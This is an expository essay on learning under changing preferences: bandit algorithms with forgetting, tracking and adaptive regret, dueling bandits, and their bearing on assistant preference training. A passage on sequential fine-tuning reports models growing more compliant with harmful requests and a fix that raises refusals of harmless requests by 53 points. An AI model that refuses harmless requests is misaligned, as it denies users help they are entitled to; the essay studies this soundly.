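A learner that never forgets can fail badly after a single change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives examples in which data from before the change keep the learner from correcting itself, an effect the paper calls belief inertia.

The simplest algorithm to fail is one that explores first and then commits to the arm that did best. If the rewards change just after it commits, it loses at least (1 − 1/K)T. A less rigid algorithm, ε-greedy, plays the arm with the best average except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, one arm always pays ½, while another pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. The changing arm's average reaches ½ only once the algorithm has collected as many ones as zeros from it. With a larger ε, the algorithm collects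 the ones faster in the second half, but it also collects more zeros in the first. Whatever the value of ε, it loses at least T/8.

UCB explores more deliberately, but it can also lose a fixed share of T. Suppose two arms pay nothing for the first 30,000 of a million rounds. UCB tries each of them 15,000 times, which shrinks their bonuses to about 0.043. After that, one arm pays 1 every round and the other pays 0.043. The arms are tied when the change happens, so UCB has an even chance of picking the worse one. If it does, the small reward raises that arm's score just above the other's and keeps it there, so UCB never tries the better arm in the remaining 970,000 rounds. The example is contrived, since real ratings are noisy and an assistant that pleased no users in 30,000 answers would be withdrawn. But the mechanism is more general, because a long record can keep a learner confident about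 an arm it has stopped checking.

Sliding-window UCB was designed to prevent this, and it does limit the damage to about one window. But no window length works well for both stable and once-changing problems. If nothing changes, the best window is the entire history, because a shorter one keeps discarding the evidence that separates two similar arms. If the rewards change once, a long window can keep the learner on the wrong arm until the old data drop out. Mendelson and Tadmor's formulas give the following minimum losses for two arms and a million rounds, with the examples in each row chosen to do the most damage to that window:

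| Window | Loss in a problem that never changes | Loss in a problem that changes once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,900 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 790 |
| 100,000 | 2,700 | 7,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 74,000 |

For every window, the larger of the two losses is at least of order (K log T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), until it reaches a fixed share of T. Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 suited to switching environments, has regret of a lower order, √(KT log(KT)), on all problems with at most one change. But this comparison concerns only growth rates. With the published constants, the lower bound for sliding windows exceeds the upper bound for Exp3.S only beyond about a trillion rounds.

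It also doesn't contradict the √T guarantee of Garivier and Moulines, which holds for a fixed gap between the arms and gets worse as the gap narrows. Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap based on the window. A developer who only cares about differences in approval of, say, ten points or more is in the easier, fixed-gap situation.

### Trying forgotten options again

Under full information, a learner that forgets old data loses only some precision, because new data on all the options keep arriving. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* presents a method that relies on this, doubling its window for as long as the shorter and longer windows give results that agree. A bandit learner can't make that comparison for an arm it has stopped playing, and once the old ratings expire, it has to play the arm again to get new ones.

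Discarding old data can lose many approvals when users' preferences are stable. Suppose 70% of users approve of detailed answers and 50% of brief ones, and these rates never change. With a window of 1,000 rounds and the bonus that Mendelson and Tadmor use, sliding-window UCB gives brief answers about 130 times in every 1,000 rounds, losing about 26,000 approvals over a million rounds. Plain UCB gives brief answers about 650 times in the same million rounds, losing about 130 approvals. (These figures ignore random fluctuations in the averages.) Each extra trial gives a real user a style of answer that the discarded data had already shown to be less popular.

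Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, found the same drawback in simulations built from film ratings and from clicks in an online fashion shop. The regret of discounted UCB grew linearly over 100,000 rounds, even when the reward distributions did not change. Any fixed γ below 1 has this effect, because the algorithm keeps returning to weak arms at a roughly constant rate. The study used only three runs per setting, so it is better evidence of this drawback than of a general advantage for sliding windows.

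Chen's version of sliding-window UCB keeps a separate window for each arm, so ratings of a popular arm can't push out ratings of a rarely used one. This reduces the need for new trials, but only because the data on an abandoned arm never expire. If that arm improves, the algorithm may not detect the change. The simulations don't reveal this weakness because every change swaps the two best arms with the two worst. The current favourite gets worse each time, which gives the learner a reason to try other arms.

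### Forgetting in continual alignment

The compromise between noise and bias applies to any system that estimates what people want from past feedback, including a reward model. To manage this compromise, a developer needs the date of each judgment. The date of the dataset's assembly is not enough if the dataset combines judgments from several years. A version of DPO that discounts old comparisons also requires the date of each judgment.

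A developer can measure a rating's age in days or by the number of ratings that have arrived since. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) suggests that calendar time often works better when feedback is infrequent and the change comes from outside. When traffic varies, neither a fixed number of ratings nor a fixed number of days is quite right. In the earlier example of approval that shifts by 0.1 a month, the best window at 100,000 ratings a month is 6,300 ratings, or about two days. At 800,000 ratings a month, it is 25,200 ratings, or about one day. Keeping the window at 6,300 ratings at that higher rate would discard everything older than about six hours.

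A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes one drift rate, but slang, facts and moral norms change at different speeds. Suppose approval of slang drifts by 0.001 per rating and approval of moral advice by 0.000001. A window of 63 ratings suits slang but leaves nearly seven times the minimum error for moral advice. A window of 6,300 makes the estimate for slang worthless. A compromise of 630 still allows an error of 0.67 for slang, which is too large to be useful. Facts can also change overnight. When an election replaces an officeholder, an answer that was right for four years becomes wrong, and gradual discounting would take far too long to outweigh its old approvals.

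The same problem arises in recommender systems. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests*, give the example of a customer who moves from liking toys to liking sport, with a period of liking both. The customer's feelings about snakes never change. Their algorithm keeps a separate record for each item and restarts only the records that no longer predict the customer's behaviour. An extended version adds a component that is shared by all items, represents stable interests and never restarts.

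This design is sensible for a shop, where a click usually concerns one product, but a rating of an assistant's answer covers its wording, accuracy and moral tone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when several preferences change separately, it is hard to tell from the rewards which one has changed, so they simplify the model. A language model developer would need separate ratings for each quality, or some other way to trace a thumbs-down to its cause.

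Forgetting by age is most dangerous for lessons that rarely come up. Suppose one rating in 10,000 concerns a request for dangerous help. More than half the time, a window of 6,300 ratings will contain none of these. Keeping the lesson barely lowers regret, because failing on all of those requests adds at most 0.0001 per round. The bandit remedy of trying forgotten options again would mean giving dangerous answers to find out whether people still object to them.

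Language models can also lose safe behaviour without anyone discarding data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this loss as a structural property of fine-tuning, since even harmless training data can cause it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) attributes it to new training that disturbs the parameters that safe behaviour depends on. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two small open models, from the Mistral and Llama families, on coding, German summaries and science questions in turn, trying all six orders. On average, both models complied with more harmful requests after this training than before, although none of the tasks involved safety.

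The remedy was to mix 500 stored safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. This is the opposite of discounting, because the stored examples keep a 9% share of the training data however old they get. In Mistral, training on the stored answers cut compliance with harmful requests to 51 percentage points below the original model's rate, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53 points. Training the model to match its original output probabilities on the same examples had much smaller effects, lowering harmful compliance by 5 points and raising wrongful refusals by 5.

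Neither method follows changes in what people want. The stored answers reflect the standards of whoever wrote them, and the original model's probabilities reflect its earlier training. If people change their views on what an assistant should refuse, the developer has to notice and replace the examples by hand.

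## Tracking regret and change of unknown size

Windows, discounting and scheduled restarts all discard data at a rate that somebody has to choose. A learner can instead keep everything it has learned, provided it never becomes so committed to one option that it can't change course quickly. Research on this approach judges a learner by tracking regret, which compares it with the best sequence of options that switches at most S times:

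tracking regret = max Σₜ μₜ(bₜ) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

The maximum runs over every sequence b₁, …, b_T with at most S switches. Tracking regret equals static regret when S = 0 and dynamic regret when S = T − 1. In the earlier example, where approval of brief answers flips from 80% to 20%, a sequence with one switch earns all 800 approvals. An assistant that always gives brief answers therefore has a tracking regret of 300 for any S of at least 1.

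### Fixed Share

The classic method is Fixed Share (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998). It assumes full information and builds on exponential weighting, the method behind Exp3. After each round, exponential weighting multiplies every option's weight by e^(ηx), where x is the reward the option earned or would have earned. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, note that exponential weighting has low static regret but no meaningful guarantee on tracking regret.

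To see why, suppose η is 0.1 in the flip example. Before the flip, brief answers earn 0.6 more per round on average, so after 500 rounds their weight has grown by a factor of e^30 relative to that of detailed answers, which have about a ten-trillionth of the total. After the flip, the ratio shrinks at the same rate it grew, so the two styles don't have equal weight again until round 1,000, when the run ends.

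Fixed Share adds one step. After the exponential update, it takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all K options. If v is an option's updated weight, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1, then

new weight = (1 − α)v + α/K

With α = 0.001 and two styles, neither weight can fall below 0.0005. The weight on detailed answers then catches up within about 130 rounds of the flip, instead of 500.

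Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, derive the guarantee from this floor. For a small α, they show that tracking regret is at most about

(ln K + S ln(K/α) + αT)/η + ηT/8

The ln K term is the regret from finding the first good option. Each switch adds at most ln(K/α)/η, because the new best option may have a weight of only α/K and must grow from there. The αT term comes from returning weight to inferior options, and the ηT/8 term comes from reacting to individual rewards. Without sharing, α is zero and the regret a switch can add has no limit.

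Setting α to about S/T and choosing the best η gives a bound of order √(ST log(KT/S)), where S is Lu and Zhang's count of the stretches between switches. For ten styles, 10,000 rounds and four switches (S = 5), this is about 700 in total, or 0.07 per round, ignoring constants. With the constants that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove, the bound for four switches is about 480.

The logarithm reflects how many sequences the learner competes with. There are about 3 × 10^19 ways to divide 10,000 rounds into five stretches and give each stretch one of ten styles, with no two neighbouring stretches sharing a style. Fixed Share does roughly as well as exponential weighting would with a separate weight for each sequence, but it stores only ten weights.

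The bound can be much lower when the best options rarely fail. Lu and Zhang give an algorithm whose regret depends on the losses of the best sequence of options. If the best style at any time disappoints only 1% of users, their formula gives a bound of about 120 instead of 700 in the same example, again ignoring constants.

A deployed assistant gets only bandit feedback, but it can still run Fixed Share on rewards estimated as in Exp3. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives a bound for this version that comes to about 2,400 in the example, or 0.24 per round.

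Bandit feedback also requires a higher floor on each style's weight. Under full information, Lu and Zhang's guarantee requires a minimum weight of only 0.00005 in this example, because the learner sees how every style performs, even those it doesn't use. Under bandit feedback, an assistant learns about a style only by using it, and at that probability it would try the style about once in 20,000 answers, while this run has only 10,000.

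### Good performance on every interval

Tracking regret is summed over the whole run, so a learner can keep it low and still fail badly for a short time. Hazan and Seshadhri proposed adaptive regret, which is the largest static regret over any unbroken interval. In many problems, the best achievable adaptive regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. A bound of that size is uninformative for an interval of 1,000 answers, because no learner could lose more than 1,000 approvals in it.

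Daniely and colleagues therefore define strongly adaptive regret, which depends on the interval's length. A strongly adaptive learner loses only about √n on every interval of n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over 1,000 answers, that is about 32 lost approvals.

Under full information, they achieve this by running many copies of an ordinary algorithm. For each power of two, they divide time into consecutive intervals of that length and start a new copy at the beginning of each interval. Late in a run of a million rounds, about 20 copies are active, with lifetimes ranging from one round to about half a million. The learner follows one at random, favouring those that have performed well. After a change, it quickly comes to favour recently started copies because they have no outdated data.

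A strongly adaptive learner also has low tracking regret, even without being given the number of switches. Suppose the benchmark sequence divides T rounds into S stretches and uses one option in each. The learner's regret is about √n on a stretch of length n, and the total is largest when all stretches are equally long, which gives about √(ST). Fixed Share, by contrast, needs an estimate of S to set α.

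Running 20 copies of a language model would take a lot of compute. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lu and Hazan, 2023) reduces the number of copies from order log T to order log log T by spacing their lifetimes further apart. In the simplest version, this raises the regret on an interval of n rounds from order √n to order n^(3/4), or from about 32 to about 180 for 1,000 rounds.

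Daniely and colleagues prove that no learner can be strongly adaptive with bandit feedback. Suppose half of all users approve of brief answers and none approve of detailed ones, and an assistant keeps its static regret over a million rounds below 1,000. It can then give at most 2,000 detailed answers on average. If we divide the run into 4,000 intervals of 250 rounds, at least one interval has an expected number of detailed answers of at most a half, so the assistant has at least an even chance of giving none there. If every user would approve of detailed answers only during that interval, the assistant may never detect the change. It loses at least 62 approvals there on average, about a quarter of the interval's length, whereas √250 is only about 16.

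*Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) shows that observing the rewards of two options per round is enough to restore a bound of about √n. A product that shows two answers side by side usually collects only the user's preference between them, not a reward for each.

### Running copies at several time scales

The impossibility result concerns performance on every interval, but a bandit learner can still have low dynamic regret over a whole run without knowing how much the rewards will change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, date the first near-optimal results of this kind to 2019. Their method, MASTER, adds change detection to a base algorithm designed for stable rewards, such as UCB.

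An assistant that has settled on brief answers may not notice when detailed ones improve, but a fresh copy of UCB would try both styles. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies at random times:

1. Take a block of 2ⁿ rounds and start one copy of the base algorithm that covers the whole block.
2. For each shorter length 2ᵐ, divide the block into intervals of that length and schedule a fresh copy on each with probability of about √(2ᵐ/2ⁿ).
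3. In each round, let the shortest copy that covers it choose the arm and learn from the reward. All other copies pause.
4. After each round, run two tests for change. If either one detects a change, discard everything and begin again with a short block. If a block ends without a detection, start one twice as long.

A block of 1,024 rounds contains on average two copies that last 256 rounds and 32 that last one round. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, but longer copies are needed to detect small ones.

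Both tests compare rewards with the base algorithm's optimistic estimate. In UCB, each arm's average reward is added to its bonus, and the estimate is the highest of these sums. If rewards are stable, the estimate is very unlikely to be below the best arm's true mean. Suppose brief answers please 60% of users and the estimate has settled at 0.62. If approval of detailed answers rises to 90%, a fresh copy of the algorithm will learn to choose them and may average 0.85 over its interval. An average so far above 0.62 would be very unlikely if rewards were stable, so the improvement test signals a change. If approval of brief answers instead falls to 30%, rewards drop well below the estimate and the shortfall test signals a change.

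Wei and Luo prove that MASTER's dynamic regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

√(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T

Here L is the number of stretches with constant rewards, and the formulas omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of arms. Even a learner that knew L and V could not improve on these rates in the worst case. The theorem also covers rewards that are linear in shared features, for which the repaired proofs for windows and discounting give only a T^(3/4) regret bound. The theorem assumes that the environment fixes all reward functions before the first round.

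### Whether the tests detect anything

According to Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Wei and Luo published no experiments with MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues worked out how large a difference its tests require. For a copy that lasts n rounds, the threshold of the improvement test is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T) / √n

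Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average reward can't differ from the estimate by more than 1. But in a run of a million rounds, the threshold is about 15.6 for a copy that lasts the whole run, and higher for every shorter copy, so the improvement test can't detect a change of any size.

Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that a run needs at least 1.24 billion rounds before both tests can work. The shortfall test has a threshold a third as high, but by their formula it still cannot detect anything below about 80 million rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two arms, the minimum rises to 143 billion. A service that collects ten million ratings a day would reach 1.24 billion in about four months and 143 billion in 39 years. MASTER's regret bound is no better than the trivial bound of T until a run exceeds 4 × 10^14 rounds, which would take about 1,100 years at a billion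 ratings a day.

They also ran simulations with five arms and up to 100,000 rounds, repeating each setting 4,000 times. In the 100,000-round runs, MASTER didn't detect any changes. Its regret was close to that of a standard algorithm that restarted at random with a probability of 5% per round. Methods that test each arm's rewards for a sudden break did better. When there were ten moderate changes, two of these methods declared 8.3 and 9.0 changes on average. In a harder version, where each change lifted the worst arm slightly above all the others, the method that had declared 8.3 changes declared only 1.2. All the changes were jumps, so the simulations don't show how well such methods handle gradual drift.

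The order of MASTER's guarantee is still correct, but it leaves out constants and logarithms so large that the theorem gives a developer no reason to use MASTER as published.

### Counting only changes that matter

A learner doesn't need to start again whenever rewards change, or even whenever the best option changes. It can continue as long as some option remains good enough. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, call an arm a unsafe once there is an interval from round s₁ to round s₂ on which

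Σₜ (maxᵦ μₜ(b) − μₜ(a)) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁))

The left side is the regret from playing arm a throughout the interval. The right side is roughly the regret a good learner would have over that interval even if rewards were stable. A significant shift occurs when every arm has become unsafe, and the count then restarts.

Of the four histories compared earlier, only the flip contains a significant shift, and it is also the only one in which staying with the initial favourite loses many approvals. In the flip, detailed answers become unsafe within the first five rounds, and brief answers become unsafe within five rounds of the change. In the near tie, the best style changes 99 times, but neither style ever falls more than about five approvals behind, and a style would have to fall about 45 behind over 1,000 rounds to become unsafe. In the shared moods and the decline, brief answers are always the best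 choice, so they never become unsafe.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, plays the remaining arms at random and drops an arm when another has beaten it by a wide enough margin over some interval. It restarts only when it has dropped every arm. Because META compares arms with one another, an outage that lowers every rating doesn't cause a restart. META occasionally replays all the arms, including those it has dropped, and a replay of m rounds can detect an average gap of about 1/√m. Over M rounds, it schedules about 2√(M/m) replays of length m, each adding regret of about √m, so replays of any one length add about 2√M in total, ignoring the number of arms. ArmSwitch, the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, is similar but schedules new trials for each dropped arm separately.

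With L* significant shifts, META's dynamic regret is at most of order √((L* + 1)KT) times log³ T. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound is never worse than the optimal bounds based on the number of switches of the best arm or on the variation budget, and META doesn't need to know either quantity. But log³ T is about 2,600 for a million rounds, so for two arms the stated bound exceeds a million unless its unspecified constant is small. Suk and Kpotufe mention a refinement that reduces the logarithmic factor to about 38. Like MASTER's guarantee, META's is more informative about how fast regret grows than about how large it would be in any particular deployment.

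### Change that depends on the learner

MASTER, META and ArmSwitch all assume oblivious change. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove that no learner can fully adapt to an unknown number of switches if an adversary can time them in response to the learner's choices. Suppose a learner limits its regret to C√(KT) against sequences with at most one switch. For any S above about C², the adversary can then create a problem with S switches in which the learner's tracking regret is at least of order

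(S/C) √(KT)

or of order T, if that is smaller. For four arms, a million rounds and 100 switches, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Loss allowed with at most one switch | Minimum loss with 100 switches |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 |

If the switches were oblivious and the reward distributions stayed constant between them, one learner could lose about 2,000 in the calm problem and 20,000 in the turbulent one, again ignoring logarithms. Against the adaptive adversary, any learner that keeps its loss to 20,000 in the turbulent problem can lose as much as 20,000 in the calm one.

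The proof uses one safe arm and several risky ones. In each phase, one risky arm is slightly better than the others, and the safe arm provides seven-eighths of that advantage. The phase ends once the learner has tried the risky arms just often enough to identify the best one. A learner that keeps searching therefore incurs regret from searching in every phase and never benefits from what it finds, while one that settles for the safe arm stays in the same phase and loses an eighth of the advantage in every round. The result holds even if the learner knows when each switch happens, so better change detection would not help.

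Users don't time their changes of taste to do the most damage, and the theorem does not show how much a learner loses when change depends only mildly on its behaviour. But some dependence is plausible. If users enjoy a new style until they have seen it 50 times, the assistant's exploration determines when they stop enjoying it.

### The price of checking abandoned options

Even when change is oblivious, a learner has to give up some reward to check options it no longer uses. Zhang calculates how much for a problem with no noise. One arm always gives a reward of ½, and n other arms give ½ − g. At some unknown time, one of those n arms may rise to ½ + g. The learner knows all of this except whether the change will happen, when, and to which arm.

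Until it finds an improvement, the learner tries one of the inferior arms at random with probability p in each round. If nothing changes, this costs gpT on average. If an arm improves, the learner needs about n/p rounds to discover it and loses g in each of them. The total loss is then at most about

gpT + gn/p

For a million rounds, one inferior arm and g = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Chance of trying the inferior arm | Loss if nothing changes | Maximum loss if it improves |
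|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The best worst-case loss is 2g√(nT), achieved by trying an inferior arm with probability √(n/T). With nine inferior arms instead of one, the loss rises from 500 to 1,500. Zhang proves that no other strategy beats this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The same trade-off holds if the improvement is temporary. Garivier and Moulines had already found that low regret in a stable problem implies high regret after a change, and Zhang's result shows that this conflict remains even without noise in the feedback.

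Zhang also compares learners that know the variation budget with learners that don't. Over all noise-free problems, the worst ratio between their losses is at least of order (T/K)^(1/4). The constant in the proof is 1/128, so this lower bound exceeds 1 only when T/K is above about 270 million. For most deployments, it therefore describes how the ratio grows but doesn't give a useful number. The bound is also compatible with the guarantees of MASTER and META, which allow a loss of order √T even if nothing changes, whereas a learner that knew its noise-free rewards were stable would need to try each arm only once.

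### Keeping options recoverable in a language model

The lesson of Fixed Share applies to repeated preference training. The ideal solution to the penalised training problem multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β). If each update uses the previous model as its reference, these factors accumulate as they do in exponential weighting. Suppose 80% of users prefer brief answers to detailed ones and β = 1. Each update then multiplies the odds of a brief answer by four. After ten updates from even odds, the model gives a detailed answer about once in a million times. If users' preferences then reverse, the model needs ten more updates to return to even odds. If 1% of the probability were split equally between the two styles after every update, the model would need only about four.

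This calculation assumes that people keep comparing both styles. If the comparisons come only from answers the model generates, a style with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in them, and the developer won't learn that it has become popular again. The floor must be high enough for people to see the style regularly, or the developer must pay raters to compare answers that the deployed model no longer gives. The floor should also exclude harmful answers, because Fixed Share restores weight to every option regardless of why the option lost it.

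Guarantees that don't require knowing the amount of change in advance are harder to transfer. They can apply when preferences change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as new slang or an election result. If the assistant's answers influence when preferences change, the guarantees of MASTER, META and ArmSwitch no longer apply, and Marinov and Zimmert's theorem rules out full adaptation to an unknown number of switches in the worst case. A developer can't tell from approval ratings alone which of these situations the assistant is in.

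## Changing preferences learned from comparisons

The algorithms described so far learn from a rating of each answer. Preference training mostly uses comparisons, and this difference affects what a learner can track. In a non-stationary dueling bandit, the learner picks two of K arms in each round and sees only which one won. The chance that one arm beats another can change between rounds.

### Preference matrices and Condorcet winners

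A preference matrix lists these chances. Its entry Pₜ(a, b) is the probability that a person prefers arm a to arm b in round t. Suppose an assistant has three styles, and each row shows how often that style wins:

| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Detailed | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatty | 30% | 35% | 50% |

Brief is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. If a*ₜ is the Condorcet winner in round t and the learner offers aₜ and bₜ, then

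dynamic regret = Σₜ ½ [(Pₜ(a*ₜ, aₜ) − ½) + (Pₜ(a*ₜ, bₜ) − ½)]

An assistant that offers one detailed answer and one chatty one loses 0.15 in that round, the average of 0.1 and 0.2. It avoids any loss only by offering two brief answers, but then it learns nothing about the other styles.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, call this strong regret and also study weak regret, which counts only the better of the two answers. Weak regret suits a product that lets the user read both answers and keep one. As long as brief answers are still the best style, an assistant can then test an alternative next to a brief answer without adding weak regret.

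### Tracking a changing winner

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proved the first dynamic regret bounds for this problem. Its algorithm runs two copies of Exp3 against each other. Each copy picks one of the two answers, and the copy that picked the preferred answer gets a reward of 1. Both copies therefore move towards the arm that is hardest to beat. A sharing step like the one in Fixed Share lets neglected arms recover after preferences change.

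If the matrix stays constant over each of S stretches, the regret is at most of order √(SKT), ignoring logarithms. If the entries of the matrix instead have a variation budget V, the bound is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta proved lower bounds of the same orders, which are also the orders for ordinary bandits. In the worst case, a learner that sees only comparisons can therefore track change about as well as one that sees rewards. But the algorithm has to know S or V in advance to achieve these bounds, and without S the first bound rises to S√(KT).

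Kolpaczki and colleagues' algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, doesn't need the number of stretches. It keeps one arm as champion and plays it against the others in turn, and each match ends when one arm reaches a set number of wins. This number grows while the champion keeps winning and drops back when the champion loses. The expected number of rounds in which neither answer is the Condorcet winner is at most

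21KM ln(K + T) / Δ²

where M is the number of stretches and Δ is the smallest margin over 50% by which a Condorcet winner beats another arm. For five styles, ten stretches, a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, the bound is about 1.45 million, which exceeds the number of rounds. The match lengths also depend on Δ, which a developer wouldn't know. Kolpaczki and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(KMT) for weak regret too, so free testing doesn't improve the worst-case order.

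Counting every change in the matrix can greatly overstate the difficulty. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example in which one arm beats two others 55% of the time throughout, while those two take turns beating each other with certainty, so the matrix changes every round although the best arm stays the same. The paper's algorithm, also called ANACONDA, has regret of order K√(ST), where S is the number of stretches with the same Condorcet winner, and it doesn't need S as an input. It works much like META. The bound has a factor of K instead of √K because the algorithm spreads its trials over all pairs of arms.

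### When significant shifts are trackable

ANACONDA's bound still counts harmless changes, such as two nearly tied arms swapping places. META avoids this for ordinary rewards by counting only significant shifts, after which no arm is still good enough. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a learner can do the same with comparisons. They proved that it can if, in every round, the arms have a ranking that meets two conditions. For any three arms A, B and C, ranked in that order:

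- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.
- *Stochastic triangle inequality*: A's margin over C is no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

In the table of styles, brief beats detailed 60% of the time (10 points above an even split), and detailed beats chatty 65% of the time (15 points above). The two conditions require brief to beat chatty between 65% and 75% of the time, so the table's 70% satisfies both. The Bradley–Terry model would predict about 74%, and its predictions always satisfy both conditions.

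Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, has regret of order √(K(L + 1)T) log³ T for L significant shifts, without knowing L. If either condition can fail, no algorithm has a comparable guarantee. Their proof of this uses three arms, which here could be the three styles. Detailed answers nearly tie with both brief and chatty ones. In each round, a coin toss decides whether brief is certain to beat chatty or chatty is certain to beat brief. An assistant that always gave detailed answers would lose almost nothing, so there are no significant shifts. But every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, and the data would look the same if brief or chatty were the style that loses almost nothing. Any learner therefore has regret of at least T/8 in some version of this problem, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

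Ordinary rewards can't produce this situation. If detailed answers have a reward within one point of each of the other two styles, those two styles are within two points of each other. The triangle inequality restricts comparisons in the same way. A similar example breaks strong transitivity instead. In it, a safe arm loses narrowly to two others. At any given time, one of those two is certain to beat the other, but which one wins changes at random.

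Users who arrive in random order could have the same effect as tastes that change by coin toss, even though no individual's tastes change that way. For example, half of the users might always prefer brief answers to chatty ones and half the reverse, with everyone nearly indifferent between detailed answers and either alternative. The impossibility result is consistent with the earlier bounds, which allow a loss of order T when the matrix and its winner change in about half of all rounds, as they do here.

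Suk and Agarwal also ran simulations with ten arms and 50,000 rounds. When the ranking changed four times, METASWIFT's average regret was 3,346, compared with 5,331 for ANACONDA and 14,142 for a method designed for stable preferences. When nothing changed, the method for stable preferences had a regret of 140, compared with 3,048 for METASWIFT. All the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model, so these results don't show how the algorithms perform when the ordering conditions fail.

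In a later paper, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, Suk and Agarwal (2024) call the two conditions "arguably unrealistic" and look for weaker ones. One option is to require only that one arm does at least as well as any other against every opponent. The remaining arms can then beat each other in cycles, but the regret bound is larger. Another option is to follow the Borda winner, the arm with the highest chance of beating an arm picked at random. Every matrix has a Borda winner, so this approach needs no ordering condition.

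The table compares the bounds for ten arms, ten stretches and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of stretches between changes of the kind named in each row. The bound in the last row is for regret measured by Borda scores, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| What counts as change | Must the learner know S? | Condition on preferences | Order of regret | Example |
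|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the matrix | Yes | Condorcet winner in every round | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| New Condorcet winner | No | Condorcet winner in every round | K√(ST) | 32,000 |
| Significant shift | No | Both ordering conditions | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| Significant change of Borda winner | No | None | (SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 |

One drawback of using the Borda winner as a target is that it depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose brief answers beat detailed ones 60% of the time. Detailed answers beat poor styles 90% of the time, while brief ones beat them only 70% of the time. Brief is the Borda winner when brief and detailed are the only styles on the list, but a developer could change the target to detailed by adding two poor styles.

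### Rising standards

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, comparisons can't reveal a change that affects every answer's score equally. Suppose a brief answer has a score of 2 and a detailed one a score of 1, and users give an answer a thumbs-up with probability σ(r). Their standards then rise, which lowers both scores by 3:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve of the brief answer | 88% | 27% |
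| Users who approve of the detailed answer | 73% | 12% |
| Users who prefer brief to detailed | 73% | 73% |

Most users were satisfied before their standards rose and most are dissatisfied afterwards, but a developer who collects only comparisons would see no change. Collecting more comparisons would not help. Comparing new answers with an older model's would not help either, because the higher standards lower the older model's scores too.

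Comparisons only measure how answers rank against each other. This is useful when the developer only needs to choose among the available answers. It is harmful when the developer needs to know whether the best one is still good enough, for instance to decide when the assistant should refer people to a professional. To find out, the developer could keep collecting thumbs-up ratings or let people reply that neither answer is acceptable.

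The shift can also differ between prompts without changing the comparisons, because people compare answers to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore can't reveal that people have become harder to please about medical advice but not about recipes. They do reveal a change that affects some answers to a prompt more than others. For example, if people start to care more about accuracy, accurate answers will win more often.

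### Changed preferences or wrong labels

When comparisons do change, the cause may not be a change in anyone's preferences. Suppose brief answers win 70% of comparisons against detailed ones in one month and 58% in the next. Any of the following would produce this drop:

| Cause | What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | 12% of users switched from brief to detailed | Follow the new labels |
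| Changed pool of raters | A group that picks brief 80% of the time fell from 75% to 45% of raters, and the rest pick it 40% of the time | Reweight the groups to match the intended users |
| Mistakes | Raters began to pick the wrong answer 30% of the time | Correct for the error rate |
| Corruption | Someone added fake votes for detailed answers, which make up 17% of the total | Remove the fake votes |

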